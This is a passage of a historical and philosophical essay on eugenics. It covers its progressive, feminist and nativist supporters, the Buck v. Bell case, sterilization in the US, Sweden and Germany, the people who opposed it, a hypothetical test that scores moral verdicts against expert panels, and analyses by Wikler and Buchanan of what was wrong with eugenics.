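Some of the most prominent British supporters were socialists. Pearson chaired Galton's 1904 lecture and called the quality of the next generation "one of the most vital of our national problems". He had little patience with individual rights, and in the 1880s had urged socialists to instill a spirit that would give offenders against the state "short shrift and the nearest lamp-post". Webb, a founder of the London School of Economics, feared that the wrong birth rates would leave Britain "gradually falling to the Irish and the Jews". The playwright George Bernard Shaw wrote in a contribution to the discussion of Galton's lecture that "nothing but a eugenic religion" could save civilization. Shaw also wanted men and women to be free to have children together without marrying, which went well beyond what Galton wanted.

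In the United States, supporters of eugenics included two leading campaigners for women's freedom. Margaret Sanger, who began as an anarchist and became the country's best-known advocate of birth control, wrote in 1921 that the most urgent problem of the day was to limit "the over-fertility of the mentally and physically defective". In 1932 she called for a "stern and rigid policy of sterilization and segregation". But she rejected the demand that healthy women have more babies for the good of the race, and insisted that a woman's first duty was to herself. Charlotte Perkins Gilman, a feminist and economist, thought that women who could earn their own living would choose better fathers for their children. Her 1915 novel *Herland* describes a country without men. Women there who have bad qualities are asked to give up motherhood for the common good, and many of them agree.

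Irving Fisher of Yale, one of the most important economists of his generation, helped found the American Eugenics Society and campaigned for immigration quotas. In 1907 he divided the world into "the educated and the ignorant" and thought that progress required the educated to dominate. President Theodore Roosevelt called "race suicide", by which he meant that inferior people were outbreeding their betters, the "greatest problem of civilization", and he scolded prosperous couples for having small families. After leaving office he wrote to the biologist Charles Davenport that society had no business letting degenerates "reproduce their kind".

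Conservatives and open racists supported eugenics as well. Madison Grant, whom Leonard calls a reactionary, wrote *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916) to warn that immigrants were swamping Americans of northern European descent. Calvin Coolidge said in 1921 that "biological laws" showed certain peoples would not mix, and as president he signed the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Eugenic ideas also appealed to some of the people Grant despised. Kelly Miller, a Black scholar at Howard University, worried in 1917 that the university's professors were having fewer children than other Black Americans.

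The movement was less united than a list like this can make it look. Leonard distinguishes the people who ran eugenic societies from the much larger number who borrowed the ideas for their own purposes. Roosevelt wanted educated women to have more children, while Sanger wanted women to decide for themselves. The list does show that people could arrive at eugenics without cruel intentions or loyalty to a particular political party. Socialists came to it through an interest in planning, feminists through an interest in motherhood, and nativists through their ideas about race.

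### The quarrel over the progressives

Historians disagree about whether eugenics had a special connection with the American progressives, the reformers who, between about 1890 and 1920, campaigned for such things as food safety rules, limits on working hours and an income tax. Leonard thinks that it did, and that historians missed the connection because they treated eugenics as a branch of social Darwinism, the supposed doctrine that society should let the weak go under, which they associated with opponents of reform. But eugenicists wanted the state to control human breeding, not to leave people alone. According to Leonard, eugenics fitted the progressives' trust in statistics to find the causes of social problems and in disinterested experts to cure them. It also fitted their view of society as something greater than its members, with a right to control them for the common good.

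The most striking evidence in Leonard's *Illiberal Reformers* (2016) is that a number of progressive economists welcomed the job losses they expected a minimum wage to cause. Economists commonly cite such losses as an objection to the policy. These progressives expected a legal minimum to push out workers they considered inferior, including many immigrants, women and disabled people, and so protect the wages and families of the rest. In a summary quoted by The New Republic, Leonard writes that the authorities could then send the "unemployable" to institutions or to "celibate labor colonies". The journalist Paul Kellogg similarly proposed admitting only immigrants who would earn at least $2.50 a day, 50 percent more than the average wage for less skilled work.

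Steinbaum and Weisberger (2017), in *The Intellectual Legacy of Progressive Economics*, accept that the early economists held "retrograde views" about race, sex and heredity. But they argue that much of the intellectual elite, including the progressives' fiercest opponents, held the same views, and they accuse Leonard of reading present-day disputes into the past.

*Race in the History of Economics* (Chassonnery-Zaïgouche, 2020) collects narrower complaints from other critics. The historian Christine Manganaro objected that Leonard's account of the minimum wage leaves out the labor movement, whose members wanted higher pay for ordinary reasons. Bradley Bateman asked why anyone should expect academic economists to have rejected something the scientific community accepted. Several reviewers noted that Leonard doesn't compare the progressives with any other group, so a reader can't tell whether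 they were worse than anyone else.

Magness (2018), in *The Progressive Legacy Rolls On*, defends Leonard. He argues that Steinbaum and Weisberger attribute similar views to the free-market side with little evidence. Their main example of a conservative opponent, the sociologist Franklin Giddings, more than once described himself as an independent socialist. Magness also quotes some of the progressives at length, including Richard Ely, a founder of the American Economic Association, who wrote of a "human rubbish-heap" of feeble people whom society should discourage from having children.

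Even critics of Leonard's *Illiberal Reformers* gave it a good deal of credit. Bateman wrote that nobody would tell the story of progressivism in quite the same way again. Mary Furner called the book a "necessary corrective" but objected that Leonard wrote as if there were a single progressive mind. Hansen (2018), in his review *Thomas C. Leonard. Illiberal Reformers*, agreed with Leonard that eugenics was accepted science in its day, not a fringe pseudoscience. Leonard conceded that he had lumped people together too much in his opening chapters.

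Leonard seems to have shown that eugenics was common among progressives and influenced how some of them defended labor laws. To show that it was distinctively progressive, he would need to search their opponents' writings just as thoroughly. If Steinbaum and Weisberger are right, replacing the progressives on a reference panel of the period with their educated opponents would have removed little of the prejudice.

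### Buck v. Bell

The best-known American sterilization case began with a doctor who wanted protection from lawsuits. In *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, Lombardo (1985) reconstructs the story from private letters and hospital records. Albert Priddy, who ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, had been sterilizing women without clear legal authority and recording the operations as treatment for "pelvic disease". In 1917 George Mallory, whose wife and daughter Priddy had sterilized, wrote to him demanding the return of another daughter and telling him, "I am a humanbeen as well as you are." Priddy threatened to have him arrested. The family sued Priddy, and a jury found in his favor, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop sterilizing patients until the law changed.

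Legislators laughed at Priddy's first bill, but by 1923 Virginia was short of money and its governor wanted to cut the cost of the state's institutions. Priddy's friend Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, drafted a new bill, borrowing wording from a model law by Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office in New York. The bill passed in March 1924 with only two votes against it. With the Mallory lawsuit in mind, Priddy suggested to the Colony's board in August that it bring a test case before any operation. The board hired Strode to prepare one. Courts in other states had struck down such laws, so Strode advised the board to postpone all sterilizations until judges had ruled on Virginia's.

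Priddy chose Carrie Buck for the test case. She was an eighteen-year-old from Charlottesville who had recently had a baby outside marriage, and her mother, Emma, was already a patient at the Colony. Priddy claimed that both women were feebleminded, and the Colony's board found that Carrie was likely to have "socially inadequate offspring". Her official guardian hired Irving Whitehead to defend her. Whitehead was a boyhood friend of Strode and had been one of the Colony's directors, in which role he had authorized some of Priddy's earlier sterilizations.

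At the trial in November 1924, Strode presented testimony from local witnesses and four experts. Laughlin, one of the four, had never met Carrie and based his conclusions on what Priddy had told him, including that her family belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of Southern whites. A Red Cross worker testified that Carrie's daughter Vivian, then about seven months old, was "not quite normal". Whitehead called no witnesses. After he lost in Virginia's highest court, he and Strode appeared before the Colony's board and advised it that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the U.S. Supreme Court.

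The Court upheld the law on May 2, 1927, by eight votes to one. Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*, wrote for the majority. Oliver Wendell Holmes was the most admired judge in the country, and he had believed for years that real social improvement would come from breeding better people. His argument ran as follows:

1. Virginia had followed a careful procedure, with notice, a hearing and appeals, so Carrie had received due process.
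2. The legislature had declared that heredity plays an important part in mental disability, and the lower court had found that Carrie was likely to have disabled children. The Supreme Court could not say that these grounds did not exist.
3. The state may ask its best citizens to die for it in war. It would be strange if it could not ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State".
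4. The Court had already allowed compulsory vaccination, in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), and the same principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".
5. The law applied only to people in institutions and not to similar people outside, but a state may begin with the cases it can reach.

Holmes ended his main argument with "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Pierce Butler, a Catholic and a conservative, dissented without giving reasons. The majority included Louis Brandeis, who had made his name as a lawyer for progressive causes, and William Howard Taft, a former Republican president.

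The Court's argument relies mostly on a poor comparison with vaccination. The Massachusetts law protected people from smallpox, a disease they could catch from an unvaccinated neighbor, and someone who refused the vaccine paid a five-dollar fine. Carrie Buck could not pay a fine instead, and the harm the state hoped to prevent was the existence of children who might need public support. Whitehead distinguished vaccination from "permanent bodily mutilation" only after he had lost, in a petition for a rehearing that the Court denied. John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy at the Colony and whose name the case carries, sterilized Carrie on October 19, 1927.

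Almost everything the Court believed about Carrie's family was false or unproven. In the summer of 1923, while her foster mother was away, her foster mother's nephew raped her, and her foster parents had her committed to hide the pregnancy. She had reached the sixth grade in five years of school, where a teacher described her conduct and lessons as "very good". Even Priddy had not called her an imbecile, then a technical term for a more severe disability than the one he attributed to her. Vivian spent a term on her school's honor roll before she died of an infectious disease at eight. Carrie married twice, sang in a church choir and helped to look after an elderly member of a family that employed her. Lombardo met her in December 1982, a few weeks before she died at seventy-six, and learned that she had been an avid reader.

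Lombardo concludes that Whitehead deliberately failed to defend Carrie. In Lombardo's view, many accounts attribute too much of the result to the popularity of eugenics and overlook three friends who used its science to dignify their private prejudices. But the friends could not have succeeded without a respectable theory that would persuade a legislature and eight judges to ask few questions, and eugenics supplied one. Lombardo also warns against treating the case only as a mistake about one intelligent woman. The law would have been no better if the Bucks had been as disabled as Priddy claimed.

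### How many people governments sterilized

The ruling encouraged other states to pass sterilization laws. Lombardo reports that twenty did so in the next ten years, most of them closely following Virginia's law. In *Imbeciles*, Cohen calls Holmes's sentence about three generations a battle cry for the movement. Virginia alone sterilized more than 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972. Lombardo puts the national total at about 60,000, while Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell* gives almost 70,000, including about 20,000 in California. The two counts probably differ because they include different years and operations.

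Swedish doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people between 1941 and 1975, according to the historians Gunnar Broberg and Mattias Tydén, whom Leonard cites. Over ninety percent were women. The Nazi government passed Germany's sterilization law in July 1933, and it took effect in January 1934. It covered people with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness and severe alcoholism, and special courts of two doctors and a judge decided each case. Historians usually estimate that Germany sterilized about 400,000 people by 1945.

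| Country | Period | People sterilized | Per 100,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | 60,000 to 70,000 | about 50 |
| Sweden | 1941 to 1975 | more than 60,000 | about 940 |
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | about 400,000 | about 600 |

The last column divides each total by the country's population in the 1930s or 1940. Sweden's rate is higher than Germany's, but the two are not strictly comparable. The Swedish total covers three times as many years and includes women who asked for the operation or had it for medical reasons, although officials pressed some of the women who signed the forms. Nearly all the German operations were compulsory. Still, Sweden was a peaceful democracy with a generous welfare state, and it sterilized tens of thousands of its citizens, so dictatorship can't be the whole explanation.

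### The killing of disabled people in Germany

German eugenicists had learned from the Americans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, German scientists and officials visited the United States to study eugenic methods there. Lombardo traces both the German law and the Virginia law to Laughlin's model. In 1936 the University of Heidelberg gave Laughlin an honorary degree.

The killing began later and went beyond anything in Laughlin's model. In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorized doctors to kill patients whom they judged incurable. Officials sent questionnaires to institutions, asking among other things whether each patient could work, and doctors who had never seen the patients decided from the answers who should die. By their own count, the program's staff had gassed 70,273 people at six institutions by August 1941. Hitler then halted the gassing of adult patients, partly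 because of public protests, but doctors and nurses kept killing with drugs and starvation until the end of the war. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the total death toll at about 250,000. Some of the men who ran the gas chambers later helped build and run the death camps in occupied Poland, where they used similar methods to murder Jews.

Most eugenicists outside Germany had never proposed killing anyone, and many had recommended sterilization as the humane alternative. A few people had talked about killing. Leonard quotes private remarks by two novelists. Virginia Woolf wrote in her diary that "imbeciles" should "certainly be killed", and D. H. Lawrence imagined in a letter a "lethal chamber" with a military band playing softly. The lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche made the serious case in Germany in 1920, in a book that favored killing people they considered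 "unworthy of life". They argued less from heredity than from the cost of care and the supposed emptiness of the patients' lives.

The United States and Sweden sterilized people for decades without starting a program to kill disabled people, so eugenics alone was not enough to produce the German one. Germany also had a dictatorship, a war, and officials who wanted the hospital beds. But eugenicists had spent years teaching doctors and the public to think of disabled people as a burden that the state might remove, which made killing them easier to propose. When the SS general Otto Hofmann was tried at Nuremberg for his part in Nazi racial policy, his lawyers submitted a document on American sterilization laws that quoted Holmes's opinion.

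## Whose agreement eugenics had, and who objected

Seven other justices joined Holmes in 1927, and by then most of the best-known American geneticists had publicly endorsed the eugenics movement. Some people conclude from this that agreement is an unsafe standard for a moral judge. On this third view, eugenicists by the 1920s were not dissenters, because the people best qualified to judge agreed with them.

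The third view is right about only some groups of experts. It is also more accurate about eugenic theory than about compulsory sterilization, which many believers in the theory opposed.

### What geneticists believed

Diane Paul and the biologist Hamish Spencer, whom Leonard cites, concluded that before the 1930s only one geneticist who followed Mendel, Thomas Hunt Morgan, rejected the idea that socially undesirable traits came from bad heredity. Morgan ran a famous fruit fly laboratory at Columbia University. *The Eugenics Movement* reports that virtually every American geneticist of note served on the advisory board of the American Eugenics Society, with Morgan a notable exception.

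Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, recounts that Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because he thought it claimed more than it could justify, but explained why only in a private letter to Davenport. In 1925 he argued in print that nobody had defined feeblemindedness well enough to trace it to a single gene. He also wrote that families share living conditions as well as genes, so crime and drunkenness might be largely "communicated rather than inherited".

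Other scientists also expressed their doubts only in letters. Allen found little published criticism before 1925, most of it in academic journals, and thinks the public got the impression that geneticists approved. An examiner who relied on published opinion would therefore have found more agreement than there was. Nobody seems to have sent scientists an anonymous questionnaire, which might have measured agreement more accurately.

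Allen nevertheless denies that nearly everyone accepted eugenic science, and he cites many critics. Several of them still supported eugenics and wanted it done better. David Heron, who worked in Pearson's laboratory, accused Davenport and his colleagues of extraordinary carelessness in 1913 because he feared that bad research would discredit the cause. Alexander Carr-Saunders complained in 1914 that eugenicists neglected the effects of environment, but in 1927 he signed a letter asking geneticists to support the Eugenics Society in London. Herbert Spencer Jennings of Johns Hopkins University gave Congress written evidence against Laughlin's claims about immigrants, and argued in 1924 that the same genes can produce very different results under different conditions. But in a 1930 book he still held that enlightened people should support effective measures to stop the feebleminded from having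 children.

Paul and Spencer's finding is therefore compatible with Allen's. Many scientists criticized eugenic research, but very few geneticists rejected the belief behind it.

Raymond Pearl, another Johns Hopkins biologist, made the most damaging attack. He had been an active eugenicist and had spoken at the movement's first international congress. Cohen relates that in the fall of 1927, several months after the Supreme Court ruled against Carrie Buck, Pearl called the movement's literature a "mingled mess" of bad social science and appeals to class and race prejudice. Allen suggests that the ruling and the fight over immigration helped bring scientists' doubts into the open. If so, much of the criticism came too late to prevent the laws that provoked it.

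### Britain's divided experts

*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes early geneticists as "far from unanimous" about eugenics. Its British examples include enthusiasts such as Reginald Punnett, who ended an early genetics textbook by comparing education to manure spread on peas, which helps the plant but does nothing for its offspring. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, sympathized with the aims of the eugenicists' society but never joined, mainly because he thought pure science should keep its distance from applied science.

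In 1927 the Eugenics Society wrote to the members of the Genetical Society to ask for their support. At its next meeting, the Eugenics Society's council elected only four of them as members. That year, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that science justified many of the things Americans did in the name of eugenics about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. But Haldane objected to eugenics that protected the rich, not to eugenics as such.

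British doctors were harder to win over. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913) reported that many doctors considered insanity and feeblemindedness hereditary, but warned that sterilization would take away the "natural right to reproduce one's kind". *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) shows that the Eugenics Society saw doctors as one of the main obstacles to its campaign for sterilization around 1930. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, thought the operation safe and sometimes desirable, but he had noticed that most of his patients had ordinary, self-supporting parents, whom no sterilization law would cover. In 1932 the British Medical Association published a committee's report. According to The Spectator (1932), half the committee's members already favored sterilization and the other half had always opposed it.

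An examiner who asked such a committee about sterilization would have had to discard the question. Many of these doctors accepted the eugenicists' views on heredity but disagreed with them about what anyone should do to a patient.

### What the public believed

Nobody knows what share of Americans supported compulsory sterilization in 1927. *Gallups galore* notes that the Gallup Poll began only in 1935. Writers on the subject usually cite a survey that *Fortune* magazine published in 1937. They report that about 66% of respondents favored sterilizing "mental defectives", 63% favored sterilizing criminals, and 15% opposed both. They seldom give the exact question, which is a serious gap because respondents could easily have answered differently if the interviewer had described a particular patient.

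The date is also a problem, because most of the sterilization laws were years old by 1937, and the public may have come to support them only after they passed. Evidence from earlier years is thin and mostly comes from campaigners. In *The Case for Sterilization*, published in 1934, Leon Whitney of the American Eugenics Society wrote that the average American had known sterilization only as "a strange or sensational term". He described its supporters as "ridiculed, even vilified". But Whitney was promoting a cause, and he may still have thought of its supporters as an embattled minority even though more than half the states already had the laws he wanted.

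### Wedgwood and Chesterton

The best-known early objector in Britain was Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal member of Parliament. In 1912 the government proposed to confine several kinds of "mental defectives" in institutions, including anyone it was "desirable in the interests of the community" to prevent from having children. The Spectator (1912) admired the courage of the clause about having children, and joked that "even Mr. Josiah Wedgwood" could hardly object to the rest of the list.

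Wedgwood objected to much of it. According to Hansard, the official record of Commons debates, he said that officials had drafted the bill for efficiency "instead of having an eye to the liberty of the subject". The bill failed that year, and the government dropped the clause about having children before it tried again. In May 1913 the minister assured members that the new version was meant to protect individual sufferers. Hansard (1913) records the interruption "By locking them up?" The minister replied that lunatics were already locked up under the law for their own protection.

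The bill became the Mental Deficiency Act, with only three members opposing it in the final vote. Community Living's *The lone libertarian* presents Wedgwood as nearly alone, and says he had no apparent interest in mental disability and simply cared about freedom. He had a little more support than that, since in Hansard he credits "some Liberals" with wrecking the earlier bill in committee. His argument has lasted well because it required no knowledge of heredity and didn't depend on the patients being cleverer than officials thought.

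The novelist and journalist G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, the year he became a Catholic, though he had written much of it before the war. He complained that the Act defined feeblemindedness so loosely that officials could treat a sulky tramp or an eccentric farm worker like a homicidal maniac. He also thought eugenicists had mistaken the effects of low wages for bad heredity. In his view, employers had made the poor wretched and now proposed to control their families instead of paying them properly. He argued that scientists had become something like an established church, with the government enforcing their doctrines.

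Most people would now accept what Chesterton said about poverty and vague definitions, but fewer would share his general suspicion of scientists, which can lead people to reject vaccines as readily as sterilization laws. A reader in 1922 couldn't have told from his record on science whether to trust him on eugenics.

### Boas and Darrow

In the United States, the anthropologist Franz Boas attacked eugenics in 1916, well before most biologists did. In a passage Allen quotes, he wrote that eugenicists had raised "nature not nurture" to "the rank of a dogma". He said they should have found out which traits people inherit before arguing about how they inherit them. But he allowed for some eugenics where rigorous study showed that a defect was hereditary, so a supporter of sterilization could have accepted his criticism and promised better research.

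The lawyer Clarence Darrow objected more bluntly in a 1926 essay called "The Eugenics Cult". A year earlier he had defended John Scopes, whose class textbook recommended eugenics. Darrow argued that nobody knew enough about heredity to plan human breeding. He also argued that the people in power would plan it to suit themselves, an objection that would hold even if the science improved.

Darrow was an odd defender of disabled people, however. In 1915, during a public argument over a surgeon who had let a disabled baby die, a newspaper quoted him as recommending chloroform for unfit children. He was right about sterilization but, if the newspaper quoted him fairly, horribly wrong about the closely related question of killing disabled children.

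### The Catholic Church

The most effective opposition came from Catholics. Cohen reports that in Colorado, where about one person in eight was Catholic, church leaders and members helped defeat four sterilization bills in a row. In New Jersey, the League of Women Voters and other reformers campaigned for a sterilization law that Catholics did much to stop. Some other legislators were uneasy. When Kentucky's legislature voted down a bill, one member argued that the legislature would have had fewer fools if such a law had been passed earlier.

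Some Catholic objections were about evidence. *Being a Progressive means never having to admit that you were wrong* (2012) quotes a history that describes a protest by John Webster Melody, a professor of moral theology in Washington. After a committee endorsed the Eugenics Record Office's model sterilization law, Melody replied that nobody had proved criminal tendencies to be hereditary. He was right to doubt the science, but he still wanted the same people confined for years. He considered segregation of the feebleminded "the only practical plan" for protecting society.

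Pope Pius XI stated the official Catholic objection in *Casti Connubii*, his encyclical on marriage of 31 December 1930. He held that public authorities have "no direct power over the bodies of their subjects" and may not harm the body of someone who has committed no crime, for eugenic reasons or any other. This is close to the rule against using force on people who have done nothing to deserve it, and it is still the standard objection to Virginia's forced sterilizations.

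But Pius also opposed voluntary sterilization, teaching that people may not destroy their own natural functions unless their health requires it. In the same encyclical he condemned contraception and divorce, and told wives to obey their husbands. Most people, including many Catholics, have since abandoned those views. Margaret Sanger supported contraception but also supported forced sterilization, so neither she nor Pius could have served as a reliable guide to both issues.

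Catholic opinion was also less uniform before 1930 than after. A few priests, including the economist John Ryan, worked with the American Eugenics Society in the 1920s, although Ryan opposed compulsory sterilization.

### The bill of 1931

The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill* explained that British law in 1931 allowed sterilization only as medical treatment, even if the patient asked for it for other reasons. That July, Archibald Church, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed to let "mental defectives" be sterilized if they, their families and medical officials consented. The Evening Post (1931) listed the Bishop of Birmingham and H. G. Wells among his supporters.

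According to Hansard, Church told the Commons that members might regard the bill as "in advance of public opinion", and he called it a first step towards compulsory sterilization. Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and fellow Labour member, attacked it as "pagan, anti-democratic, anti-Christian, unethical". The Commons rejected the bill by 167 votes to 89.

Aylward and McGuire found that 130 of the 167 opponents were Labour members. Some opponents doubted that people with serious mental disabilities could meaningfully consent. The other main objection was the bill's effect on the working class. Supporters complained that members had voted against the bill out of fear of religious constituents. If so, some of them reached the right answer for a poor reason.

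The defeat also hurt some people who wanted sterilization for themselves. Aylward and McGuire examined 47 letters sent to the Eugenics Society between 1930 and 1936 asking about sterilization. Nine of the writers considered themselves disabled and wanted to avoid passing on a condition. One man with deformed hands and feet, whose sixth child was born with much the same condition, asked for the operation and later let the Society publicize his case. Most people today would let him have the operation. Wedgwood's concern for liberty supports his request, but the Pope's teaching forbids it.

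### Black American thinkers

Opposing racism did not reliably lead people to oppose eugenics. *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* reports that Black leaders of the 1920s such as W. E. B. Du Bois feared that white people would keep the benefits of eugenics for themselves, and that Black organizations demanded eugenics for Black Americans too. This is roughly right about Du Bois, who wrote in 1932 that the least intelligent and fit part of the Black population was having the most children. Kelly Miller had much the same worry about the small families of Howard University professors.

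Both men changed the theory to suit their own purposes, keeping the belief that some people inherit more ability than others but rejecting the claim that some races do. They mostly wanted educated couples to have more children and poor couples to have access to birth control, aims very different from Virginia's forced sterilization law. By 1936 the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a Black newspaper that favored birth control, was telling its readers to oppose sterilization programs.

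Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2024), in *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science*, name Horace Mann Bond alongside Jennings as an early skeptic. In 1924 Bond, a young Black scholar, pointed out that Black recruits from some Northern states had outscored white recruits from some Southern ones on the Army's First World War intelligence tests, which suggested that the tests measured schooling. Allen notes that the journalist Walter Lippmann had made a similar argument a year earlier. A panel of American psychologists would probably have trusted the tests over Bond and Lippmann.

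### Scoring a supporter and an opponent

Suppose two people take an agreement test in 1927 and differ only about compulsory sterilization. As in Philadelphia, the test has ten questions and a pass mark of nine in ten. Three questions describe a state hospital that sterilizes someone without consent. Both people give the panel's answer to the other seven. The examiner keeps a question only if at least 90% of the panel agree on the answer.

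| Panel | Evidence | Likely verdict on sterilization | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American geneticists | Nearly all the leading ones advised the eugenics society, and few objected in print | acceptable | 10 of 10, passes | 7 of 10, fails |
| State legislators | Many states passed laws, but others voted bills down | divided, so the examiner drops the questions | 7 of 7, passes | 7 of 7, passes |
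| Catholic clergy | Priests campaigned against bills in several states | wrong | 7 of 10, fails | 10 of 10, passes |
| General public | No polls from the 1920s | unknown | no score | no score |

The first row fits the third view, but it is partly a guess. A geneticist could believe that feeblemindedness was hereditary, and even advise a eugenics society, without wanting surgeons to operate on people by force. If only 80% of the panel approved of forced surgery, the examiner would drop the three questions and the opponent would pass.

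The result in the legislators' row also depends on which legislators the examiner chose. Virginia's legislators passed their law almost unanimously, so a panel of them would have given the same result as the geneticists. According to Cohen, 28 of the 48 states had such laws by 1931.

The *Fortune* survey, if we use it for the missing row, shows that the public was divided too. Two-thirds is a large majority, but it is well short of 90%, as is the 65% of voting members who rejected Church's bill. An examiner who used only settled cases would therefore have dropped compulsory sterilization from most of these tests. The opponent would then not fail for opposing it, but the supporter would pass too, and a hospital could not tell from the certificate whether to trust either of them with Carrie Buck.

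None of the four panels includes the people the state proposed to sterilize. George Mallory's 1917 letter to Priddy shows that at least one family could state the moral objection clearly without a theory of heredity.

### When eugenics was ahead of opinion

Eugenics was plainly a vanguard position from 1865 until about 1900. Galton had few followers in that period, and there were no eugenic laws. By 1913, educated people in Britain and the United States commonly believed that bad heredity caused poverty and crime, and Parliament passed the Mental Deficiency Act with hardly any opposition. American geneticists came close to a public consensus on that belief between about 1910 and 1925. Compulsory sterilization laws spread through the United States mainly in the decade or so after that, as more scientists began to object.

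Experts and the public may even have been moving in opposite directions by the time of the *Fortune* survey. In 1936, a committee of the American Neurological Association opposed most of the existing sterilization laws, according to Time's *Sterilization Flayed*. The committee found no scientific basis for a sterilization program and recommended that any sterilization be voluntary. The New Atlantis quotes its remark that "the race is not going to the dogs". A supporter of compulsory sterilization in 1937 would have agreed with most of the public but not with these neurologists. In 1915, experts would probably have been more likely than voters to agree with such a supporter.

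In Britain, sterilization remained the cause of a reforming minority. Galton in 1865 and Church in 1931 are therefore good examples of reformers at odds with general opinion, although more than a third of the members who voted sided with Church. The American geneticists of about 1920 are a better example of experts agreeing on a mistake.

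## What was wrong with eugenics and what ended it

The American geneticists of about 1920 were mistaken about heredity, but people today condemn eugenics mainly for what governments did to patients. An agreement test can miss factual errors like the geneticists', because the examiner usually states the facts in the question and asks for a moral verdict. A judge with decent principles and false beliefs about the world can pass the test and still recommend something terrible.

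### Separating the moral error from the factual one

The factual and moral errors were separate, and correcting either one would have ended Oliver Wendell Holmes's support for sterilizing Carrie Buck. If he had kept his moral views but known the truth about her family, his case for the operation would have failed, because it relied on her being likely to have disabled children. If he had believed everything Harry Laughlin said about heredity but shared Josiah Wedgwood's view of liberty, he would still have opposed the law.

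Better biology would have done little for some patients in American institutions, because they did have severe conditions that their children might inherit. They needed judges who thought that the state may not operate on people against their will to improve the next generation. The moral error was therefore more basic than the factual one, although the factual error better explains why so many well-meaning people supported eugenics.

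The eugenicists weren't wrong about everything, either.

| Belief | Fact or value | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity explains part of the difference between people in mental ability | Fact | Broadly right, according to studies of twins and adopted children |
| A single recessive gene causes most feeblemindedness | Fact | Wrong. The label covered conditions with many causes, including infections and birth injuries |
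| Poverty and crime run in families because of heredity | Fact | Mostly wrong, since relatives also share homes, schools and incomes |
| Each generation will be less able than the last unless the state acts | Fact | No such collapse occurred. Intelligence test scores rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century |
| The state may sterilize people without their consent to improve the next generation | Value | Nearly everyone rejects it |

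Ronald Fisher, the leading founder of modern statistics, worried about decline for most of his career. He thought it had brought down earlier civilizations, and he wanted family allowances that would encourage the most able people to have more children. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) reports that later data did not support the simple pattern he feared, in which people with lower intelligence scores have more children. Early researchers had often asked schoolchildren how many siblings they had. Fisher was as well equipped as anyone to notice that this sample was biased, because it left out adults without children, who turned out to be common among people with low scores.

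### Wikler's search for the wrong in eugenics

Most people would say that the wrong was coercion. *Looking into the shadow* describes how writers who want to separate modern genetics from the old eugenics point to bad science and discrimination, and treat coercion as the worst fault of all. But much of eugenics was not coercive. Galton favored compulsion for some people, but he thought it far more important to encourage the ablest to have children, and American fairs that gave prizes to "fitter families" didn't force anyone. The philosopher Daniel Wikler, in *Can we learn from eugenics?* (1999), looked for a wrong in the idea of eugenics itself rather than in particular programs. He rejected four candidates:

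- **Replacement.** Eugenicists wanted to replace some kinds of people with others instead of helping the people who already existed. But a couple who wait for an epidemic to pass before having a child also choose one possible child over another, and nobody objects.
- **A single ideal.** Eugenicists assumed that everyone should admire the same sort of person. Many of them did, but parents with very different ideals still want their children to be healthy, as Galton's animals did.
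- **Coercion.** Forced sterilization violated people's freedom to have children. It was a grave wrong, but some eugenicists relied on persuasion.
- **State control.** Eugenicists treated having children as the state's business. But governments also pursue public health for the good of the whole population, and a social goal isn't wrong just because it is social.

Wikler concluded that the moral problem is one of justice. He developed the point in a book with Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Norman Daniels, which includes what they call an autopsy of eugenics. *The problem with reproductive freedom* (Cavaliere, 2019) quotes their central question of who would benefit and at whose expense. Eugenics programs confined, sterilized and murdered people whose genes eugenicists did not want, while any benefits would have gone mostly to people who were already doing well.

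Forced surgery in Virginia would still have been wrong if the state had picked patients by lottery from every social class and paid them generously, so justice alone doesn't explain what was wrong there. Wikler can agree, because he was asking about eugenics in general. His answer is more useful for voluntary programs, where the poor may still bear most of the burdens. The philosopher Michael Sandel goes further and holds that the drive to perfect human beings is misguided whatever the means.

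Historians have another reason to doubt that coercion was the only thing wrong with eugenics. Paul (2001), in *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics*, noticed that enthusiasts for genetic engineering and their critics tell nearly the same history, which emphasizes the Nazis and forced sterilization. The enthusiasts can reply that they force nobody. The history's lesson about reproductive freedom helps the critics less than they suppose, because many of them want the state to restrict what parents may do.

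Paul discusses Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and called eugenics the meddling of a "scientific priestcraft". Wallace wanted to make everyone's wealth equal, expecting that women would then refuse to marry idle, sickly or weak-minded men and that the human race would improve without eugenic laws. His plan didn't require sterilization, but it still assumed that the world would be better off without the children of sick and disabled people.

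Wikler and Palmer (1992), in *Neo-eugenics and disability rights in philosophical perspective*, attribute part of the eugenics movement's bad reputation to "guilt by association" with the Nazis. But they think eugenicists deserved the rest, because even the liberals among them cared too little about the rights of disabled people, and their proposals went far beyond what the science supported.

### Buchanan on trusting the experts

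A common explanation of what went wrong is that eugenicists gave up individual rights for the greater good. Allen Buchanan, in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), sums up the usual moral as "More Kant, less Bentham!" and thinks it is mistaken. In his view, people who believed in rights could support forced sterilization because they also held false beliefs about heredity. He describes three ways they could have reasoned:

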